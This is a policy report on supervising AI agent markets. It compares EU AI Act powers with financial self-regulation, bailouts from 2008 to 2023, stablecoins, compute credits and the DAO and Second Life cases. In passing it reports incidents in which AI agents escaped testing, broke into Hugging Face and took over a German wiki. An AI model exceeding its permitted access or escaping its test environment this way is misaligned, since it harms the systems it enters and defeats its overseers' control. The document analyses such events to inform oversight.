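The European Union has the strongest powers over AI developers, but has barely used them. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The other regimes are narrower, voluntary or not yet in force.

| Regime | What it provides | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Demands for documents, tests of models, orders to fix problems, limits on sale, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission is still gathering information about the incidents |
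| EU Digital Services Act | Duties on illegal content and the protection of minors, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | ChatGPT has until the end of December to comply |
| Illinois law | Audits of AI developers | Audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | Promises by six companies on internal controls and outside auditors | Signed in September, voluntary and unenforceable in court |
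| UK regime for critical third parties | Supervision of suppliers that many financial firms depend on | Rules in force since January 2025, but only for suppliers that the Treasury designates |

Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also keep a model off the EU market, which is one of its new powers according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a large developer, losing that market could cost more than the fine.

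So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received letters about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A separate set dealt with safety and outside testing. On 6 November, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, which ones affected Europe and what the companies have changed, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

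The Commission can fine a company that answers a formal request with false or incomplete information, which METR cannot do. It can also test a model itself if the answers aren't good enough. But it has to know what to ask. In September, OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents had taken over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the report as the first of its kind since the new powers began. The Commission had announced no enforcement step in response.

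It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the Act has its own boundary problem, because a rule that starts at the point of sale would miss some of the most capable systems. The break-in was mainly the work of an internal model that customers would never have used.

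Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is divided across the AI supply chain, a problem that the UK regime for critical third parties partly addresses. Regulators can inspect a designated supplier directly, require it to report serious incidents and, as a last resort, forbid it from serving financial firms. Extending a perimeter this way is cheaper than licensing every AI company. But the regime covers only services to the financial sector, so a market where agents trade furniture or data would remain outside it.

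Public regimes bind companies that would not volunteer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Act still applies to Meta, but the Act's strictest duties rely heavily on what developers declare about their own models. In November, campaigners and researchers sent EU leaders an open letter asking for the means to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company had used.

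### Self-regulation with a public supervisor

A regulator that takes four months to send questions can't stop an agent that does its damage in two days. Reed and colleagues go further, arguing that after-the-fact supervision stops working for managing the risks of autonomous AI. Operators therefore have to respond first. US securities markets have combined private enforcement with a public supervisor since the 1930s, with mixed results.

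The worst failures happened where a private body's members profited from the conduct it was supposed to police. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a forerunner of FINRA, owned the market and had all the quotes, but outsiders found the pattern.

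Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, and dealers in several large companies' shares began using odd eighths almost at once. The SEC did not censure the NASD until August 1996, finding that it had given dealers too much influence over enforcement. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. Publishing data about an agent market could similarly expose a problem that the market's operator has reason to ignore, and sooner than an official inquiry would.

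The New York Stock Exchange had a similar failure a few years later. Between 1999 and 2003, firms that managed trading on its floor made money by dealing ahead of their customers' orders. In 2004, five of them agreed to pay about $242 million, and a year later the SEC found that the exchange had failed to police them.

Public supervisors miss violations too. Over 16 years, the SEC received repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known investment fraud. It investigated him more than once but didn't discover the fraud before he confessed in December 2008. FINRA and its predecessor had also inspected his brokerage. A second enforcer helps less if both accept the same documents from the company they are checking.

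Despite this record, financial self-regulation has features that policing by AI operators still lacks. Most brokers must join FINRA. The SEC can inspect FINRA and must approve most of its rules. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, and in 2024 a US appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case. SpaceX had no comparable appeal when OpenAI withdrew its models from Cursor, although it could sue if it thought OpenAI had broken the contract or competition law.

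Agents act too quickly for every suspension to wait for a review. A better rule would let an operator suspend a customer immediately but require it to give a regulator its reasons within a few days. The regulator could lift a suspension that looked like an attack on a competitor. It could not examine millions of routine suspensions, so it could review only those that affect large businesses or competitors, and a sample of the rest.

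Operators also need an incentive to look for incidents they would rather not find. A reporting deadline would help only if it ran from the incident as well as from its discovery, because otherwise companies that monitored their agents less would discover fewer incidents and face fewer deadlines. Regulators could reduce the penalty when a company found and reported an incident itself, and increase it when the victim noticed first. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have done better than OpenAI in July, though both would have had to explain why they took so long.

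## Emergency rescues that extended the financial perimeter

When lending outside the financial perimeter collapses, a government may have to decide within days whether to protect people it never promised to protect. The US government chose to protect them in 2008, 2020 and 2023, and tightened some of its rules afterwards. The rules for agent markets could grow in the same way, but only if losses outside a sandbox were large enough to worry a government and somebody could cover them.

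### Why a promise of full value can cause a run

A money market fund typically promises to buy back each share for a dollar on any working day. It can keep this promise only while most investors stay, because it has lent their money out. If it loses 1% on a bad loan, investors who leave immediately still get a full dollar, and those who stay share the whole loss. So every investor has a reason to leave first, even if they think the fund's other loans are sound.

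When many investors withdraw from a fund at once, it has to sell assets quickly to pay them. That lowers the price of similar assets in other funds, whose investors then have reason to leave too. The funds also stop making new loans, so companies that borrow from week to week run short of cash. A government that waits may face a collapse far larger than the original loss. A guarantee can stop the run cheaply, because investors who are sure of being repaid don't need to rush to withdraw.

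### September 2008, day by day

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. On 16 September the fund valued that debt at zero, cut its share price to 97 cents and delayed withdrawals by seven days, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Original Money Market Fund Breaks the Buck* (2008).

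Most of the damage came from the run. The $785 million loss would have been 1.3 cents per dollar if shared among all the original investors. But the fund reportedly had only about $23 billion left by then, and $785 million is 3.4% of that, which fits the 97-cent price. A court later divided the remaining money equally among the investors who were still waiting, who got back about 99 cents on the dollar.

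Murau (2017) points out in *Shadow Money and the Public Money Supply* that most other funds had parent companies that could support them, but Reserve was a family business without one. Investors withdrew $230 billion from US money market funds in the week after Lehman failed, according to the New Bagehot Project's *The Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility (US)*. *Twenty-Eight Money Market Funds That Could Have Broken the Buck* (Cipriani, Holscher and colleagues, 2013) reports that the run slowed only when the government stepped in.

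On 19 September 2008, the Treasury offered to insure any publicly offered money market fund that paid a fee. It made up to $50 billion available, although the funds held about $3.4 trillion. The guarantee covered only what investors already held that day, so bank depositors could not get it by moving their savings into the funds. The Treasury collected about $1.2 billion in fees and never had to pay a claim.

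On the same day, the Federal Reserve offered to finance purchases of the funds' asset-backed commercial paper, the kind of short-term debt that conduits sold. It couldn't legally buy the paper itself, so it lent money to banks that did and agreed to bear any losses. The banks had to pay the value recorded in the fund's accounts instead of the depressed market price, because a sale at a loss could have pushed another fund's share price below a dollar. The Fed also approved direct loans to the funds but soon dropped the plan. Some funds had no authority to borrow, and others feared that news of a loan would frighten investors.

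The peak amounts for 2008 in this table come from Wiggins and Metrick (2016), in *Commercial Paper Market Facilities*.

| Federal Reserve programme | Announced | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to banks that bought asset-backed paper from money market funds | 19 September 2008 | $152 billion |
| Purchases of new commercial paper from the companies issuing it | 7 October 2008 | $351 billion |
| Loans to banks that bought a wider range of assets from money market funds | 18 March 2020 | A little over $50 billion |

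Banks repaid every loan under the first programme with interest, according to the Federal Reserve's *Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility (AMLF)*. But the Fed had designed the programme in a hurry, and a review later found that some funds selling commercial paper might not have faced heavy withdrawals. The Fed did not exclude such funds until June 2009.

New rules followed slowly. In 2010 the SEC set modest limits on the risks that money market funds could take. In 2014 it ended the fixed one-dollar price for institutional prime funds, which lend mainly to companies and banks, and introduced fees on withdrawals in a crisis. Funds that hold government debt kept the fixed price. A proposal to make money market funds hold capital, as banks do, failed.

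### The rescues of 2020 and 2023

The new rules did not prevent another run. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in institutional prime funds within two weeks. The 2014 rules let a fund charge a fee or suspend withdrawals if its most easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. Investors left fastest from funds close to this limit, because they wanted to get out before the fund could stop them. In 2023, the SEC removed the link between the limit and these fees and suspensions.

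The Fed responded with a programme much like the one in 2008. Congress had banned the Treasury from guaranteeing money market funds again, but suspended the ban that same month. A promise not to rescue anyone is hard to believe when the legislature that made it can withdraw it as soon as a crisis begins.

The 2023 rescue indirectly reached a stablecoin, USDC. When regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March, USDC's issuer, Circle, held $3.3 billion of the token's roughly $40 billion in reserves there. Losing all of it would have cost holders about 8 cents per token, but by Saturday USDC had fallen to about 87 cents. People could sell the token all weekend, but Circle couldn't pay out dollars normally until the banks reopened.

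On Sunday evening the US authorities promised to repay all of the bank's depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. Circle, which issues USDC, was one of those depositors, and USDC was back near a dollar on Monday. Nobody had guaranteed USDC itself, but its holders benefited from the rescue because Circle's deposits were protected.

### How a rescue changes private claims

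Murau describes bank deposits as private promises that the state supports with insurance and emergency loans. Before 2007, companies and investors also treated money market fund shares, overnight repo and conduits' commercial paper as cash. Only private guarantees supported these claims. In the year after Lehman's collapse, the state guaranteed the fund shares and lent freely against repo, which gave both much of the protection that deposits had.

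Conduits' commercial paper got no such guarantee. The Fed instead lent to the banks behind the conduits. Those banks bore most of the losses, and investors stopped treating the commercial paper as cash. Murau argues that these emergency decisions largely determined the permanent rules. The support for repo and government money market funds has officially ended, but the experts he interviewed expected it to return in a crisis.

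The events of 2020 partly confirm this view. The Fed stepped in again, but it also supported prime funds, which Murau thought had lost their place in the publicly supported money supply after the 2014 rules. Taking away a claim's official status evidently doesn't prevent a later rescue if enough people still use it to store cash.

Murau draws on the legal scholar Morgan Ricks, who argues that shadow banks' short-term debts work like deposits. In his book *The Money Problem*, Ricks proposes allowing only licensed institutions to issue such debts on a large scale, with open public support. The perimeter would then expand before a crisis instead of during one. But the law would have to define which debts count as money, and that would create a new boundary problem.

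The main objection to rescues is that people who expect one will take more risk. Suppose an unsupervised market pays 1 percentage point more per year than a supervised one, but has a 5% chance each year of a collapse that costs investors 30%. The expected loss is 1.5% a year, so investors who weigh only the averages should stay in the supervised market. If they expect the state to rescue them in two collapses out of three, the expected loss falls to 0.5% and the unsupervised market offers the better average return. A guarantee stops the rush back to protected banks that Goodhart describes, but it may leave more money outside the perimeter to protect next time. A fee paid in advance would reduce this problem. In 2008, the Treasury began charging only after the run had started.

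### Stablecoins that agents hold

No government would rescue agent payments at their present size. But agents use the same stablecoin, USDC, as many people, so a rescue for those people would also protect the agents' money, as the 2023 rescue did.

If USDC lost its value, the principals whose agents held it would lose money, as would sellers that had not yet converted the USDC they had earned. Circle could cover a small loss from its own funds, as it promised to do in 2023. The Fed could cover a larger one by lending to banks that bought Circle's reserves, much as it did for money market funds. The GENIUS Act bars issuers from claiming that the US government backs their tokens, but investors in money market funds had no government guarantee either until 19 September 2008.

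In return, the government could require Circle to keep less of its reserves in bank deposits above the insurance limit. It could also restrict a guarantee to wallets with a verified owner. An owner who wanted to stay anonymous would have to accept the loss or sell the tokens at a discount to someone who qualified. Announcing this condition beforehand would give ordinary users a reason to register and do more for containment than adding it after the money was safe. But it could make a run worse, because owners of unregistered wallets would sell at the first sign of trouble.

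### Prepaid credits for computing

AI companies already sell prepaid credits for computing or model use. If customers could transfer these credits freely, agents might start paying one another with them. If the provider then failed, losses would fall on anyone who had accepted its credits as payment, as well as on the customers who had prepaid.

A run on computing credits would differ from a bank run. Suppose a provider has sold credits for 1 million processor-hours and can supply 1,000 each hour. If everyone tries to use their credits at once, the last customer waits 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A central bank, which can create dollars in an afternoon, can't create processors. The state could refund customers in dollars, but a refund wouldn't help a company that needed the computing that week if rival providers were full.

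Another provider is the most plausible rescuer, because it could honour the credits to win the customers. Several providers might also share the cost, but they would have to agree quickly. In October 2007 three of the largest US banks proposed a joint fund to support the market for debt issued by conduits, but they abandoned it by December because the industry couldn't agree on it.

A rescuing government could require providers to keep prepayments in a separate account, or limit how many credits they sell relative to their capacity. A ban on transferring credits between customers would be simpler. It would keep the credits from becoming money, but it would also stop customers from reselling credits they no longer needed.

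### Agent services that firms can't do without

A company that replaces its payroll staff with agents may have nobody left who can pay the wages if the agents stop. The losses would fall on its employees, suppliers and customers, many of whom never chose to rely on agents. A bankruptcy, a cyberattack or a safety order could cause this crisis by interrupting the service, even if no one withdraws money.

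Governments have paid to contain interruptions like this. Carillion, a contractor that cleaned British hospitals and served school meals, collapsed in January 2018. The government funded its services while other suppliers took over, but let the shareholders lose their money. In September 2025, after a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, the government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to protect the carmaker's suppliers.

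An AI operator whose service nobody could replace would also be harder to discipline. OpenAI could pause some of its training in 2026 because few customers depended on that training from day to day. A regulator would hesitate much longer before suspending agents that ran payroll for a million people, even if the agents were misbehaving. The operator would know this and could take more risks.

Of the three candidates, this seems the most likely to force a rescue, because it doesn't require agents to hold much money. The most useful rule would require firms in essential sectors to keep a second supplier and regularly practise switching to it. The backup could be an open-weight model on the firm's own servers. That would weaken operators' control over agents in general, but it would let a regulator shut down one operator without stopping wage payments.

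### Halting the agents

An operator can stop every agent on its platform at once, and governments have done something similar with bank withdrawals. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every US bank for about a week. Inspectors reopened the sound ones with emergency support from the Fed, and people brought their cash back. The closure covered the whole banking system, and depositors had a reason to trust it when it reopened. The Reserve Primary Fund's delay applied only to that fund, and investors ran from others.

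Unlike Roosevelt, an operator could stop the software but still let people withdraw their money by hand. That would slow a run without trapping anyone. However, agents on privately owned hardware would keep running and withdraw their principals' money first. Users who expected this would have a reason to prefer agents that no operator could halt.

A halt also does not reverse the original loss. If a stablecoin's reserves are short by 8%, the shortfall will remain when the agents start again. Halting works best against a mistake that somebody can fix during the pause, such as a faulty price feed.

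### Reversing the DAO theft

The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's own currency, roughly 14% of all ether in existence. A bug made the program pay out a withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June someone used the bug to request the same money repeatedly and took 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

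The fund's own rules kept the stolen ether in a separate account for about a month. Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software that moved the ether to a program where investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the new version on 20 July. It changed only the balances connected with the fund, so everyone else's payments were not reversed.

Some users refused because they believed nobody should rewrite a ledger, and they kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. The thief still had the stolen coins there. After a similar split, every USDC token would exist on both ledgers, but Circle would have only one dollar to back each pair. Circle would have to choose which ledger to honour, so its decision could matter more than the users' vote.

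The DAO case shows that a large group can reverse a theft without a court, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The money had not left the ledger, everyone knew where it was, and the group had weeks to act. In an agent market, a thief might spend the money on goods or trade it for another token within minutes. Reversing the payments would then shift the loss from the victim to a merchant who had already delivered.

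After the reversal, Ethereum's users refused another rescue. In 2017 a bug locked about 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and the next year holders voted against releasing it. The locked ether was only about 0.5% of the total, which meant that far fewer people had a stake in the outcome than in the reversal. These two cases suggest, but can't establish, that a ledger's users, like governments, may rescue only people whose losses many others share.

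### The bank that failed in Second Life

Second Life is a virtual world run by Linden Lab, where users trade in Linden dollars that they can exchange for US dollars. One user set up a bank there called Ginko Financial, which offered about 0.1% interest a day, or 44% a year. Its head, who would not reveal his real name, said in an interview that the bank kept about 5% of deposits in reserve.

In the summer of 2007 Linden Lab banned gambling, which removed about 5% of the virtual economy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Financial Woes in Second Life* (2007). A run on the bank Ginko followed. Ginko limited withdrawals and then turned deposits into "perpetual bonds", which soon lost most of their value and ceased to exist in October. The losses were an estimated $700,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Fleecing of the Avatars* (2007). One depositor, a parks worker near Chicago,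 lost $144 that she had earned partly by hosting games.

Linden Lab issued the currency and could have created enough Linden dollars to repay the depositors, whose estimated losses equalled only about 5% of the $13 million in circulation. That might have lowered the value of everyone else's money, and it would have rewarded people for trusting an anonymous banker who promised 44%. The company denied responsibility for losses between users. No government stepped in either, and the virtual economy survived.

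In January 2008 Linden Lab gave two weeks' notice that it would ban anyone from offering interest without a government registration or a bank charter. In its *Policy regarding inworld banks*, it said that it "can't and won't become a virtual banking regulator". It relied instead on the existing financial perimeter outside its virtual world. Ramasastry (2008) noted in *Second Life Bans Cyber Banks and Unregulated Financial Institutions* that the company apparently accepted licences from any country. A banker could therefore, in principle, have looked for a country with lenient rules.

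The announcement caused another run, and one bank, JT Financial, closed its cash machines for a time and then limited withdrawals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Banking Crisis Hits Second Life*. Another, BCX, owed its depositors $20,000, GCN (2008) reported. About a dozen banks closed.

Second Life's experience is good evidence that an operator can remove a whole type of business within weeks, and that doing so can cause losses. But it is weak evidence about whether a government would refuse to rescue a larger agent market, because losses of $700,000 spread over several hundred people threatened no employer or real bank, and most users could log off. People also had to visit a virtual cash machine to withdraw their money, whereas agents could react to an announcement in seconds.

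An operator closing unlicensed banks in an agent market would therefore do better to freeze their balances before announcing the ban. It could then divide what was left among depositors in proportion to their deposits, as the court did with the Reserve Primary Fund. That would remove the advantage of withdrawing first. It would not recover money a banker had already converted to dollars, and with reserves like Ginko's, depositors might get only about 5 cents on the dollar.
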